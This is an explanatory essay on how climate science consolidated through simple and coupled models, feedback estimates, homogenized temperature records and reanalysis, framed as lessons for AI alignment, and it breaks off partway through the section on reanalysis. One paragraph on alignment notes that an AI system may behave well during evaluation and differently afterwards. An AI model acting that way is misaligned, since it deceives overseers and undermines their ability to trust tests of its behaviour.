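# How climate science consolidated through shared models, intercomparison projects and IPCC assessments, and what this shows for AI alignment

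## What did climate science need to learn, and why could it not run the experiment?

Climate science is the study of how the atmosphere, oceans, ice, land and living things together produce the Earth's climate, and of what makes it change. Burning coal, oil and gas adds carbon dioxide to the air, which absorbs heat that would otherwise escape to space. Since the middle of the twentieth century, the field's main question has been how much this will warm the Earth, and how soon.

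Climate researchers have only one Earth, so they cannot double the carbon dioxide on one planet and compare it with an identical, unaltered one a few centuries later. Nor can they rerun the twentieth century without industrial emissions. Observed warming could come from carbon dioxide, a brighter sun, fewer volcanic eruptions or a slow exchange of heat between ocean and air, and several of these can act at once. Waiting does not help much, because the ocean takes up heat slowly and the full effect of a given amount of carbon dioxide comes long after the gas is emitted.

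In 1965 US President Lyndon Johnson asked his science advisers to report on pollution, and their report included a 23-page appendix on carbon dioxide. *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (Peterson, Connolley and Fleck, 2008) recounts the panel's warning that recoverable fossil fuel reserves could triple the carbon dioxide in the air, and that burning only a fraction of them could bring "measurable and perhaps marked" climate change by 2000. "Man is unwittingly conducting a vast geophysical experiment," the panel wrote. It was a bad experiment by laboratory standards, because nobody could repeat it and several influences were changing at once.

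### The basic concepts

Weather is what the atmosphere does at a particular time. Climate is the statistics of weather over a long period, including both the averages and the spread around them. The classical averaging period is 30 years, according to *Annex VII* (2021), the glossary to the sixth assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that tiny differences in its starting state grow until a forecast for a particular day becomes worthless. Its statistics can still be predictable. We can't forecast the temperature in Oslo on a given day ten years from now, but we can predict that July there will be warmer than January.

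A climate model is a computer simulation of the atmosphere, and usually of the ocean, land and ice, that solves physical equations on a grid. It uses the wind, temperature and humidity in each grid box to compute their values a short time later, and repeats this step until it has covered a century or more. The IPCC uses the term more widely, to include models as simple as a single balance of incoming and outgoing energy. In a coupled model, the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice components exchange heat, water and momentum as they run. When the simulated trade winds over the Pacific weaken, for example, warm water spreads east and weakens the winds further. A model of the atmosphere alone, with sea temperatures set in advance, cannot produce this feedback.

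Radiative forcing is the change that an outside factor causes in the Earth's energy budget, measured in watts per square metre. Added carbon dioxide causes a positive forcing because less heat escapes, while a large volcanic eruption causes a negative one because its haze reflects sunlight. A positive forcing warms the planet until it again loses as much energy as it takes in. The amount of warming depends on feedbacks, which are responses to warming that increase or reduce it. For instance, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat.

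If F is the forcing, ΔT is the warming, and λ is the extra heat that the planet sheds to space for each degree of warming, the climate settles when λ × ΔT = F. The final warming is therefore ΔT = F/λ. With invented round numbers, a forcing of 4 watts per square metre and a λ of 2 give a warming of 2°C. If feedbacks hold back half of that extra heat, λ falls to 1 and the same forcing gives 4°C. Much of the disagreement about future warming is therefore about the value of λ.

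Researchers usually report the response as one of two numbers. Equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) is how much the global surface eventually warms after carbon dioxide doubles and the climate settles. The IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was 3°C. Transient climate response (TCR) is the warming reached by the time carbon dioxide doubles if it rises by 1% a year, which takes about 70 years. TCR is smaller than ECS because the ocean is still absorbing heat at that point and the surface has not finished warming.

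Internal variability is climate fluctuation without an outside cause. During an El Niño, for example, the tropical Pacific releases heat and the globe is warmer for a while, though neither the sun nor the make-up of the air has changed. Such fluctuations can hide a trend forced by an outside cause for years, or be mistaken for one.

A scenario is an assumed path for future emissions and land use, such as one in which carbon dioxide emissions fall to zero by 2050. A projection is the simulated response of the climate to a scenario. A prediction starts from the present state of the climate and estimates what will happen, for example whether an El Niño will develop next winter. If a modeller projects 4°C of warming under high emissions and emissions then stay low, the cooler outcome does not refute the model, because the modeller did not claim that emissions would be high.

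### The field before 1979

In 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius published the first estimate of climate sensitivity, in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature*. "Carbonic acid" was then the name for carbon dioxide. He used the American astronomer Samuel Langley's measurements to estimate how strongly carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb heat from the ground. Assuming that the atmosphere and the ground each lose as much heat as they gain, he worked out the ground's temperature at several concentrations of carbon dioxide, for every ten degrees of latitude and each season. He held cloud cover and the heat carried by winds and currents constant. He calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the ground by about 5°C near the equator and about 6°C at high latitudes.

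Arrhenius also noticed that each equal step in temperature requires multiplying the carbon dioxide concentration by the same factor. In modern notation, ΔT ≈ S × log₂(C/C₀), where C₀ and C are the old and new concentrations and S is the warming per doubling. This is why researchers still quote sensitivity per doubling. Under this rule, which Arrhenius claimed only for the range he had calculated, going from 300 to 600 parts per million warms the Earth as much as going from 600 to 1,200. He also calculated a feedback from snow. When falling temperatures cover bare ground with snow, the snow reflects more sunlight and the ground cools further, by 5.7°C in his first calculation and about 2°C after he corrected for clouds and the height of the absorbing air.

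Arrhenius was trying to explain the ice ages, which members of the Physical Society of Stockholm had been debating. He concluded that carbon dioxide at 55 to 62% of its 1890s level would make the middle latitudes 4 to 5°C colder. Coal was a side issue. His colleague Arvid Högbom estimated that a year's coal burning added about a thousandth to the carbon dioxide already in the air. Arrhenius thought a doubling would take too long to concern anyone then alive, though later accounts differ on the figure. Peterson and colleagues give 3,000 years, while Archer and Pierrehumbert (2011), in *The Sky is Rising!*, give 1,000.

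Guy Stewart Callendar, an engineer who did climate research in his spare time, argued in *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature* (1938) that people were already warming the Earth. He estimated that fuel burning had added about 150,000 million tons of carbon dioxide to the air in half a century, that three quarters of the gas was still there, and that it was warming the Earth by 0.003°C a year. He then averaged weather station records by hand and found that the land had warmed at about twice that rate. He also compared city stations with rural ones to check that growing towns were not producing the trend. *On increasing global temperatures* (Hawkins and Jones, 2013) compared his series, built from 147 stations, with a modern one that draws on more than 2,000 stations by 1935, and found a correlation of 0.81.

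Most of Callendar's contemporaries were not persuaded. Sir George Simpson, soon to head the Royal Meteorological Society, called the link between carbon dioxide and temperature "rather a coincidence", according to the magazine Nautilus. Reviewers doubted both the radiation calculation and the old measurements of carbon dioxide, and most scientists dismissed the idea until better data on infrared absorption arrived in the 1940s and 1950s. Some of the doubts were fair. Callendar held the temperature of the air fixed and left out the water vapour feedback that Arrhenius had already worked out. Archer and Pierrehumbert also report that scientists now think the human influence did not rise above natural variability until the 1970s, so the warming Callendar attributed to carbon dioxide largely had other causes. Hawkins and Jones suspect a mixture of an internal fluctuation, recovery from large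 volcanic eruptions, the sun and some human influence. They add that Callendar was perhaps lucky that the observed rise exceeded the one he expected. He had the mechanism right and the temperature record nearly right, but he could not show that carbon dioxide had caused the warming, because he had no second Earth without coal burning to compare with ours.

He also lacked a good measurement of carbon dioxide itself. The American chemist Charles David Keeling provided one from stations in Antarctica and on Mauna Loa in Hawaii, where local sources of the gas interfere little. Peterson and colleagues date the stations to 1957, and the continuous Mauna Loa record begins in 1958. By 1965 the record showed an unmistakable rise, far faster than Arrhenius had assumed. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald, at the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory in the United States, published a computer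 calculation in which doubling carbon dioxide warmed the Earth by 2°C.

In 1963, however, J. Murray Mitchell used data from nearly 200 weather stations to show that the globe had warmed from the 1880s to about 1940 and had cooled since. Reid Bryson, a climatologist at the University of Wisconsin, blamed aerosols, the fine particles that industry and farming put into the air. At a symposium in 1968 he showed that dust in the Caucasus had risen in step with Soviet economic output. At the same meeting, Mitchell calculated that there were too few particles to explain the cooling. In 1971 S. Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider estimated that four times as much aerosol might cause an ice age. Critics soon found that Rasool and Schneider had overstated the cooling and understated the warming from carbon dioxide, and some other researchers concluded that aerosols would warm the Earth.

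The 1963 eruption of Mount Agung in Bali, which put a known amount of particles into the air, helped settle this question. James Hansen and colleagues added those particles to their model, and the simulated cooling matched the observed cooling in size and timing. By 1978 they had concluded that greenhouse warming had become the larger influence.

Journalists and politicians have since claimed that climate scientists of the 1970s expected an ice age. To test this, Peterson and colleagues searched the archives of the American Meteorological Society, *Nature* and the journal library JSTOR for work from 1965 to 1979 that bore on climate over the coming decades to a century, and followed up the references they found. They counted 7 papers that pointed to cooling, 44 that pointed to warming and 20 that were neutral. The warming papers drew nearly three quarters of the citations, and the cooling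 papers drew 12%. Because they followed references by hand, the search is hard to reproduce exactly. They also counted a paper as pointing to warming if it merely calculated the effect of doubled carbon dioxide, even if it made no forecast. The count is better evidence of what researchers were working on than of what they believed. However, 24 leading climatologists surveyed in 1977, after a harsh American winter, also tended to expect slight warming.

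The literature therefore favored one conclusion well before there was a group of scientists who could state it jointly. Climate research in these years consisted of "separate threads of research pursued by independent groups of scientists", in the words of Peterson and colleagues. Meteorologists compiled temperatures, geochemists measured carbon dioxide and dated corals and sediments, and oceanographers studied how fast the sea mixes. Each group needed numbers that another group held. For example, how much carbon dioxide stays in the air depends on how fast the ocean takes it up. Callendar assumed that the ocean needs 2,000 to 5,000 years to turn over, while two decades later Roger Revelle and Hans Suess concluded that it would absorb the gas within about ten years. A meteorologist who wanted to project warming had to choose between such estimates in a field outside their own.

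In 1930 the Serbian engineer Milutin Milankovitch calculated that regular changes in the Earth's tilt and orbit should cause ice ages. Few scientists accepted this, partly because his dates did not match geologists' belief that there had been four short ice ages. That belief was wrong, and new dating of corals and ocean cores revived his theory in the 1960s. In 1976 James Hays and colleagues used it to forecast a slow drift towards glaciation over several thousand years, and they stated that the forecast left out the burning of fossil fuels. A coming ice age was therefore compatible with warming on a much shorter timescale, which readers of magazine stories about the cold winters could easily miss.

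### Preparadigmatic fields and consolidation

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a field preparadigmatic if it lacked shared problems and standards. Researchers in such a field disagree about which questions matter and what would count as answering them, so each school starts again from its own foundations and results do not accumulate. The term only partly fits climate research before 1979. Nobody disputed the laws of radiation or motion, and meteorology and geochemistry each had settled methods, but the study of climate as a whole lacked common questions. When Bryson addressed the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1972, he had to propose some: how large a climate change must be to matter, how fast the climate can change, what drives the changes, and how sensitive the climate is to small changes in those drivers.

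Here, consolidation means that researchers come to share problems, tests and statements of what is known. ECS became a shared problem, and a panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney gave a joint estimate of it in 1979. Modelling groups acquired shared tests when they began to run identical experiments in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). The IPCC, founded in 1988, produces the shared statements. A consolidated field does not need unanimity or a single method. Two groups within it can disagree about ECS for decades, as long as they mean the same quantity by it and accept the same kinds of evidence.

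AI alignment is the work of making an AI system's behaviour and aims match what its developers intend. For highly capable systems, Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, sets a stricter standard, which is that their objectives and behaviour should stay acceptably compatible with human values even in the worst case, under attack and in unfamiliar conditions. Alignment researchers can look to climate science because the systems that worry them most do not yet exist and some of the failures they fear are too dangerous to provoke as a test. An aircraft maker can bend a wing until it snaps, but Navaie points out that nobody can ethically "test to failure" when the failure might be a catastrophe for civilisation. Alignment also lacks the long accident records on which aviation safety rests. Its researchers work with today's weaker systems and disagree about how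 far the results will carry over to stronger ones, much as climate researchers had to ask what the brief cooling after Mount Agung's eruption could teach them about a century of carbon dioxide. Unlike the climate, which behaves the same whether or not anyone is measuring it, an AI system may behave well during an evaluation and differently afterwards, so a passed test can mislead researchers.

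## How much of a climate model follows from known physics?

Climate researchers cannot double the carbon dioxide on a second Earth, so they simulate the effect. How much to trust the result depends on where the parts of the simulation came from. Much of a climate model consists of laws that physicists established for other purposes, and some of it rests on laboratory measurements of how gases absorb heat. The rest consists of approximations that modellers adjust until the simulated climate resembles the real one, and sceptics of the models focus mostly on these.

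### Conservation laws on a grid

A model divides the air into boxes and keeps accounts for each one. Air, water, energy and momentum can pass into a neighbouring box or change form, but they cannot appear from nowhere. For water vapour, the account over one time step is:

new vapour = old vapour + inflow − outflow + evaporation − condensation

The energy account includes absorbed sunlight, the infrared radiation the box gains and loses, and the heat that vapour releases when it condenses. Momentum follows Newton's second law, with pressure differences, friction and the Earth's rotation speeding up, slowing or turning the wind. The ocean component tracks similar quantities in seawater, with salt in place of vapour.

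These laws contain no number that a modeller could raise or lower to get more warming. The approximation comes from the grid, because each box has only one temperature, one humidity and one wind. *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, 1979) reviewed five simulations by two American laboratories. The coarsest grid had boxes of 8 degrees of latitude by 10 of longitude, each larger than France in the middle latitudes. Boxes in most current global models are about 100 kilometres across.

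### Radiation

Carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb infrared radiation at particular wavelengths, which physicists can measure in the laboratory. A radiative transfer code uses these measurements to work out how much radiation each layer of air absorbs and emits. The most detailed codes calculate the immediate effect of added greenhouse gases with an error below 1%, according to Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021) in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the IPCC's sixth assessment. Climate models use faster, rougher versions, which differ from one another.

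Forster and colleagues therefore took most of the forcing from the detailed codes. Doubling carbon dioxide from its 1750 level of 278 parts per million gives 3.75 watts per square metre once the upper atmosphere has adjusted. They used climate models only for the quick changes lower down that happen before the surface warms. The lower atmosphere warms a little and radiates 0.60 watts more to space, while changes in clouds, water vapour and surface reflectivity add 0.78. Plants cause some of these changes, because they release less water when carbon dioxide is plentiful. The total is 3.93 watts per square metre, plus or minus 0.47.

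The Charney panel put the forcing at about 4 watts, correct to within 25%. Four decades of work since then have narrowed the error without much changing the number. The calculation still required care, and the panel noted that an interim report by MacDonald and colleagues from the same year had arrived at 6 to 8 watts.

### Processes smaller than a grid box

A thundercloud is a few kilometres wide, so a model with 100-kilometre boxes cannot simulate one. Modellers instead use a parameterization, a formula that estimates the combined effect of all the clouds in a box from the box's average temperature, humidity and wind. The conservation laws limit the formula, since the water that rains out must have been in the air, but they do not determine how much cloud forms or how high it reaches.

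The simulations in the 1979 review differed on this point. Syukuro Manabe's group let convection carry heat and moisture upward only where a layer of air was saturated and unstable. James Hansen's group, at NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, also let convection pass through drier, stable layers and did not let the rising air mix with its surroundings, so clouds rose higher in Hansen's model. When the groups doubled carbon dioxide, high cloud in the tropics increased in Hansen's runs and decreased in the one Manabe run that allowed clouds to change. The tropics warmed by 2.5 to 3°C in Hansen's model and by a little over 1.5°C in Manabe's.

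Hansen's group then put Manabe's convection formula into a version of its own model with fixed sea temperatures, and much less vapour and cloud reached the upper air. The panel concluded that Hansen's runs probably overstated the feedback from high cloud and vapour and that Manabe's understated it. Both groups had used the same laws of motion and radiation, but their different convection formulas probably caused much of the difference between their simulated tropics.

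### From forcing to warming

Equilibrium warming is given by ΔT = F/λ, where F is the radiative forcing and λ is the extra heat the Earth sheds per degree of warming. This relation shows how much each part of the physics contributes.

Suppose first that nothing changes except temperature. A warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature T, so each extra degree adds 4σT³ watts per square metre, where σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸). At the Earth's average surface temperature of 288 kelvin, or 15°C, this is 5.4 watts per square metre. The greenhouse effect keeps about 40% of the surface's radiation from reaching space, so only about 3.3 of those watts escape. A more careful calculation by Forster and colleagues gives 3.22, a figure called the Planck response. Doubling carbon dioxide reduces the heat escaping to space by 3.93 watts per square metre, so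 it would warm the surface by 3.93/3.22, or 1.2°C.

But warmer air can hold more water vapour. The Clausius–Clapeyron equation, a nineteenth-century result in thermodynamics, gives the fractional increase per degree as L/(RT²), where L is the heat needed to evaporate a kilogram of water (2.5 million joules), R is the gas constant for water vapour (461) and T is the temperature in kelvin. The increase is 6.5% at 15°C and slightly over 7% near freezing. If relative humidity stays the same, meaning the air remains equally close to saturation, the amount of vapour rises by about 7% per degree, and λ falls.

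Forster and colleagues combine this feedback with a smaller opposing one, which arises because the upper air in the tropics warms more than the surface and radiates more heat away. Together, the two feedbacks reduce λ by 1.30. The snow and ice feedback reduces λ by a further 0.35, and clouds by 0.42. Changes in vegetation and atmospheric chemistry almost cancel out.

The table adds these one at a time. The warming at each step is the forcing divided by λ. The last column shows the final warming when one term moves across its "very likely" range, which should contain the true value with 90% probability, while the others stay at their central values.

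| Term | Change in λ | λ so far | Warming so far | Final warming if only this term varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planck response | | 3.22 | 1.2°C | 2.9 to 4.2°C |
| Water vapour and upper-air warming | −1.30 | 1.92 | 2.0°C | 2.9 to 4.1°C |
| Snow and ice | −0.35 | 1.57 | 2.5°C | 2.8 to 4.3°C |
| Clouds | −0.42 | 1.15 | 3.4°C | 2.3 to 6.1°C |
| Vegetation and chemistry | +0.01 | 1.16 | 3.4°C | 2.8 to 4.4°C |

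The total is somewhat above the IPCC's best estimate of 3°C, which also draws on the temperature record and past climates.

Clouds account for far more of the spread than any other term, partly because the other feedbacks magnify their effect. If clouds were the only feedback, reducing λ from 3.22 to 2.80 would add about 0.2°C to the warming. When the other feedbacks are included, λ is already small, so the same reduction adds 0.9°C. For the same reason, the range extends further upward than downward.

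### Why clouds are difficult

Clouds cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and warm it by trapping heat from below. Charney and colleagues estimated that 1% more cloud at every level would cut absorbed sunlight by 0.9 watts per square metre and the heat lost to space by 0.5, for a net cooling of 0.4. The cloud feedback is therefore a small difference between larger quantities, and it depends on which clouds change.

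High clouds rise as the planet warms. Their tops stay at about the same temperature, so they radiate no more heat to space even though the surface below them is warmer. Forster and colleagues estimate this feedback at 0.22 watts per square metre per degree, which amplifies warming. The broad sheets of cloud that spread from the tops of tropical storms probably shrink, which lets more heat escape and reduces warming (−0.15), though Forster and colleagues have low confidence here.

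Low clouds over cool subtropical oceans mostly reflect sunlight. A warmer sea thins them by mixing in more of the dry air above, while a stronger lid of warm air over them tends to preserve them. Climate models disagree about the balance, and for years this was the largest source of disagreement in the cloud feedback. Researchers narrowed it by measuring how real clouds respond to the two influences from season to season and year to year, and by simulating small patches of cloud in fine detail. They found that low clouds decrease with warming, which adds about 0.2 to the feedback. Forster and colleagues concluded with high confidence that clouds as a whole increase warming, with half the uncertainty of the previous assessment. Their range for the total cloud feedback still runs from −0.10 to 0.94.

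### Manabe and Wetherald's single column

Researchers had worked out the first two rows of the table well before they had a usable global model. In 1963 the German meteorologist Fritz Möller calculated the warming from doubled carbon dioxide and found that the answer varied greatly with his assumptions. He decided that the theory linking carbon dioxide to climate change had become "very questionable", as Mitchell recounts in *How a 1967 study greatly influenced climate change science*.

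Four years later Manabe and Wetherald showed that the method was at fault. They represented the whole atmosphere as one column of air with average sunlight and no winds, land or seasons. From a starting temperature profile, they calculated the radiation absorbed and emitted at each height and stepped the column forward in time until it lost as much energy as it gained. Where radiation alone would have made the air cool too steeply with height, the model moved heat upward, as rising air does. *Manabe's Radiative–Convective Equilibrium*, a 2022 review, attributes the model's success to three choices: linking the surface closely to the air above it in this way, keeping relative humidity fixed, and treating radiation realistically enough.

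The convective link between surface and atmosphere mattered because a surface that warms also loses more heat through convection, which a calculation of radiation alone leaves out. The assumption of fixed relative humidity mattered because it allowed water vapour to increase with temperature. When Manabe and Wetherald instead held the absolute amount of vapour fixed, the column was about half as sensitive.

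They ran the model with carbon dioxide at 150, 300 and 600 parts per million. *Carbon dioxide heats the atmosphere* (2021), a Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences diagram of the work for which Manabe shared that year's Nobel Prize in Physics, shows that the surface warmed by 2.36°C when carbon dioxide doubled and cooled by 2.28°C when it halved. These nearly equal changes fit Arrhenius's rule. The upper atmosphere cooled as the surface warmed, whereas a brighter sun would have warmed both.

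The column had no snow feedback and its clouds did not respond to warming, so 2.36°C should be compared with the 2.0°C in the second row of the table. The later work changed the radiation data and the details but not the basic account.

### From one column to a coupled model

Climate scientists use a hierarchy of increasingly complex models. Energy-balance models, such as those Mikhail Budyko and William Sellers published in 1969, are a step above the single column. They divide the Earth by latitude and let heat spread towards the poles. They include the snow and ice feedback but have no real geography and do not calculate winds. Three-dimensional models of the atmosphere over a simplified ocean come next. All five simulations in the 1979 review were of this type, and three of them treated the ocean as a "swamp", a wet surface that allowed evaporation but could not store heat. Full coupled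 models, the most complex, also include ocean currents.

Charney and colleagues trusted the warming because they could explain it physically in the simple models and then find it again in the complex ones. A large model's result can come from a hard-to-find error in one of its many formulas, but that error is unlikely to have produced the same result in a model of a single column of air, which lacks most of those formulas. Large models can also be used to test the assumptions in simple ones. In 1967, Manabe and Wetherald imposed constant relative humidity, while in current global models humidity follows from evaporation, winds and rain. Forster and colleagues report that changes in relative humidity contribute 0.00 to the feedback in those models, with a standard deviation of 0.06, which supports the assumption.

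Global models produce extra warming in the polar regions. Idealised models without the snow and ice feedback do too, because warmer air carries more moisture, and thus more heat, towards the poles.

Disagreement between simpler and more complex models can also be useful. In most full models, the climate becomes more sensitive as it gets warmer. Most models of intermediate complexity do not show this, and Forster and colleagues explain that they usually lack a detailed treatment of water vapour and clouds, which cause most of the effect. The simpler models are therefore wrong here for a known reason. Regional rainfall is harder to check in this way, since a single-column model has no regions.

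### Does tuning produce the answer?

Modellers adjust their formulas until the output looks right, and critics object that the warming may therefore merely reflect what the modellers expected. A cloud parameterization, for example, contains quantities that nobody knows precisely for a whole grid box, such as how quickly droplets turn into rain or how much surrounding air a rising plume draws in. Modellers choose values for these quantities within a plausible range.

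Modellers usually tune for the planet's energy balance. With a λ of 1.16, a spurious surplus of 1 watt per square metre would eventually warm the simulated Earth by almost 0.9°C, even with no change in carbon dioxide. A small error in cloud cover can easily cause such a surplus, so modellers adjust the clouds until incoming and outgoing energy match.

Tuning can change a model's sensitivity substantially, but it could not plausibly remove the warming. In 90% of the sixth-phase CMIP models, the Planck response lies between 3.1 and 3.3, and the combined feedback from water vapour and upper-air warming between 1.14 and 1.45. Both follow from radiation and thermodynamics, and adjusting a cloud formula hardly affects them. The cloud feedback varies much more, from −0.08 to 1.1. To bring the total warming back to 1.2°C, clouds would need a feedback of about −1.65, well below the assessed range,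 which starts at −0.10.

The Charney panel called cloud modelling "one of the weakest links" and warned that a model adjusted to match today's clouds might still get their response to carbon dioxide wrong. Later work supported this warning. Older models had too much ice and too little liquid water in the clouds over the Southern Ocean. Warming turns ice into droplets, which reflect more sunlight, so the clouds in those models strongly limited warming in that region. When several groups corrected the clouds to agree better with satellite observations, this effect weakened, and the sensitivity of some models rose above the range that the IPCC considers very likely.

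This episode also counts against the idea that modellers steer towards an agreed number, since these groups published results far from it. But a group can still partly choose its model's sensitivity by adjusting the clouds until the simulated twentieth century warms by the observed amount. The model's agreement with that record is then no longer independent evidence for it.

### Simulating storms directly

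Modellers can also shrink the boxes until the equations of motion produce storms directly. With boxes about 3 kilometres wide, a model can simulate large thunderstorms without a convection formula, and so without the choice that divided Manabe's group from Hansen's. But halving the width of the boxes takes eight times as much computation, because it requires four times as many columns of air and time steps half as long. Going from 100 kilometres to 3 multiplies the computation by about 37,000, even without adding layers. Several groups now run such models over the whole globe, but simulating the many centuries that the deep ocean needs to settle is still impractical at this scale.

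Models with finer grid boxes still need some parameterization. Forster and colleagues point out that simulations which resolve storms still depend on formulas for turbulence and for the formation of droplets and ice, and that the results for tropical high cloud vary with the formulas used. They therefore did not rely on such simulations alone to determine how much the high cloud shrinks.

Low subtropical clouds are harder still to simulate because the turbulence that sustains them is much smaller than a kilometre. Researchers use even finer grids over small patches of ocean. These simulations gave a feedback of up to 2.5 watts per square metre per degree of warming within the patch. Such clouds cover about 8% of the globe, so the worldwide feedback is up to about 0.2. This suggests that estimates based on year-to-year changes in observed clouds may be somewhat low.

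## How do scattered measurements become one climate record?

Researchers check simulated climates against a measured record, but no single instrument measures the temperature of the whole Earth. They assemble the record from readings that weather stations, ships, buoys, balloons and satellites have taken since about 1850. Most of the people who took those readings wanted to forecast the weather or sail safely, and few cared whether their thermometer would agree to a tenth of a degree with one in another country fifty years later. Such small differences matter because the warming amounts to a degree or so over a century.

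### Agreements between states

In 1853 twelve delegates from nine seafaring countries met in Brussels to agree on a uniform way of observing the weather at sea (Ivanov 2020, *WMO Anniversaries*). Their standard logbook produced the oldest continuous weather record that covers much of the globe. Thirty-two delegates from 20 governments met in Vienna in 1873 and began what became the International Meteorological Organization. By then the telegraph let forecasters map the weather over a continent at a single moment, but only if stations observed at the same hours and reported in compatible units and codes. Some countries used British units and others metric, and ships' crews measured sea temperature in different ways.

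The organization was an association of weather service directors, and its standards were only recommendations. *Meteorology as Infrastructural Globalism* (Edwards, 2006) describes how, from 1905, the directors planned a worldwide network to collect monthly averages from about 500 land stations, two for each area roughly twice the size of France. Most of the data came by post in inconsistent forms. The volume of data for 1911 appeared in 1917, and some later ones were up to thirteen years late. A director could not commit his government to pay for a station or change its observing hours, but many directors feared that politicians would interfere if governments joined.

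In 1947, thirty-one governments signed a convention that replaced the old association with the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a United Nations agency. A country could still refuse a standard if it gave its reasons. The Soviet Union, for example, kept observing every two hours, although most members preferred every three. Edwards argues that the WMO gradually got countries to conform through meetings, training and equipment. By 1972 it and the UN's development programme had spent about $55 million on weather services in poorer countries, and the instruments they donated were built to WMO standards.

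In 1963 the WMO's members approved the World Weather Watch, which linked national networks into one system for collecting and distributing observations. The Cold War helped, because both superpowers wanted global weather data and had satellites to gather it. Cuba and the United States kept exchanging weather reports during the 1962 missile crisis. But the Soviet Union withheld the positions of some northern stations, so the US Air Force estimated them by testing which positions best fitted several months of weather maps.

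Forecasters can tolerate a new thermometer that reads slightly high, but a climatologist may mistake the change for warming. In 1992 the WMO and its partners therefore set up the Global Climate Observing System, which specifies what countries should measure for climate purposes and how consistently. Since about 2000 an international fleet of Argo floats, now numbering nearly 4,000, has measured ocean temperature and salinity down to 2,000 metres, usually every ten days. Modellers can test their simulations against the heat stored in that water.

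### Buckets and engine intakes

Homogenization means removing the effects of changed instruments and methods from a record. The best-known example is the change in how sailors measured sea temperature. Crews used to haul up a bucket of water and put a thermometer in it. Water in a canvas bucket cools on deck as some of it evaporates, so the readings were too cold. Engineers could instead measure the seawater piped in to cool the engines, but the ship warmed that water before it was measured. During the Second World War, many ships switched quickly to engine-intake readings.

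Suppose, with invented numbers, that bucket measurements are 0.3°C too cold and engine-intake measurements are 0.3°C too warm. If buckets supply 80% of the readings, the average error is 0.8 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × 0.3 = −0.18°C. If intakes later supply 80%, the error becomes +0.18°C, and the sea appears to warm by 0.36°C even though its temperature hasn't changed. To correct the record, researchers subtract the estimated error for each period, which requires knowing how large each method's error was and which ships used which method. Because logbooks often leave out the method, the Met Office, the British weather service, produces 200 versions of its sea temperature record, each with different plausible assumptions.

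Sandford and Rayner (2026), in *Addressing the World War 2 Warm Anomaly in HadSST.4.2.0.0*, revised the HadSST record because the war years still looked too warm. In the old record, the average for 1941 to 1945 was 0.21°C above the midpoint between the averages for the five years before and the five years after. Chan and Huybers (2021), in *Correcting Observational Biases in Sea Surface Temperature Observations Removes Anomalous Warmth*, had estimated the true excess at between −0.01 and 0.18°C. Sandford and Rayner traced the problem to the assumed error in engine-intake readings, which ranged from 0 to 0.5°C for the war years. Every version of the record that assumed an error below 0.2°C left the war years too warm. The large studies that supported small errors all dated from 1960 or later, when intakes had become more accurate.

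They raised the range to between 0.2 and 0.5°C. They also added 0.45°C to each reading in a Japanese set whose compilers had dropped the tenths of a degree. Together these changes lowered wartime sea temperatures by about 0.1°C, raised those of the 1930s by about the same amount and cut the excess to 0.11°C.

Sandford and Rayner chose the new range partly because it gave a plausible excess, so the smaller excess is weak evidence that they chose correctly. The land records are better evidence because they did not use land temperatures to make the correction. These records show a dip in 1942 and 1943 that appears in the new sea record but not the old one.

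Other researchers have approached the same problem differently. Carella (2018) inferred a ship's method from how much its readings rose and fell over a day, using drifting buoys for comparison. Cowtan compared sea temperatures near the shore with those at coastal and island weather stations. The problem continued after the war. Davis found that from 1950 to 1975 the unadjusted intake readings show the sea cooling while the bucket readings show it warming.

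Correcting the old bucket readings raises the early temperatures and so makes the long-term rise smaller, although critics sometimes suspect that such adjustments create the warming. Some other revisions make the rise larger. The fourth generation of the Met Office's record, released in 2019, raised estimates of recent sea temperatures by about 0.1°C and of ocean warming since the late nineteenth century by around 13%, according to climatechange.ie's *Major update to ocean-heat record could shrink 1.5C carbon budget*.

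### Several teams and overlapping data

To combine the readings, a team first works out how far each one departs from the local average over a fixed period, such as 1961 to 1990. Teams use departures because a mountain station is colder than one in the valley, but both tend to have warm years together. The team then averages the departures within grid boxes, weights the boxes by area and combines the land and sea data.

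Several groups build climate records separately, including the Met Office, the US agencies NASA and NOAA, and the non-profit Berkeley Earth, and they make different choices. For instance, the Met Office's sea record leaves a grid box empty if no ship reported from it, while other groups estimate the missing value from nearby data. Sandford and Rayner compared their sea record with three others and found close agreement after 1970 and substantial differences before 1920. Three of the four show a cool spell between about 1890 and 1920, while the fourth, by Duo Chan and colleagues, shows gradual warming.

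The teams use many of the same thermometers, so their agreement is good evidence against processing mistakes but poor evidence against an error that all the instruments share. The land and sea records can check each other because some errors affect only one of them. For example, heat from a ship's engine room can bias sea temperature readings but doesn't affect weather stations. Two of the sea records lose this independence because their makers adjusted them towards land temperatures. Sandford and Rayner warn that if every team did this, the records would agree more closely than the evidence justifies.

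### Reanalysis

Averages of thermometer readings give little information about winds, humidity or the air above the oceans. A reanalysis fills these gaps by feeding old observations into a modern weather forecasting model. The most widely used one is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It gives the state of the atmosphere every hour from 1940 onwards, at 137 heights and in boxes about 31 kilometres wide.

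ECMWF's computers start from an estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment and run the model forward for half a day. They work out what each instrument would have read if the forecast were right, and compare this with what it did read. Then they move the forecast towards the observations and start the next forecast from the corrected state. For a single temperature, the correction is:

corrected value = forecast + K × (observation − forecast)

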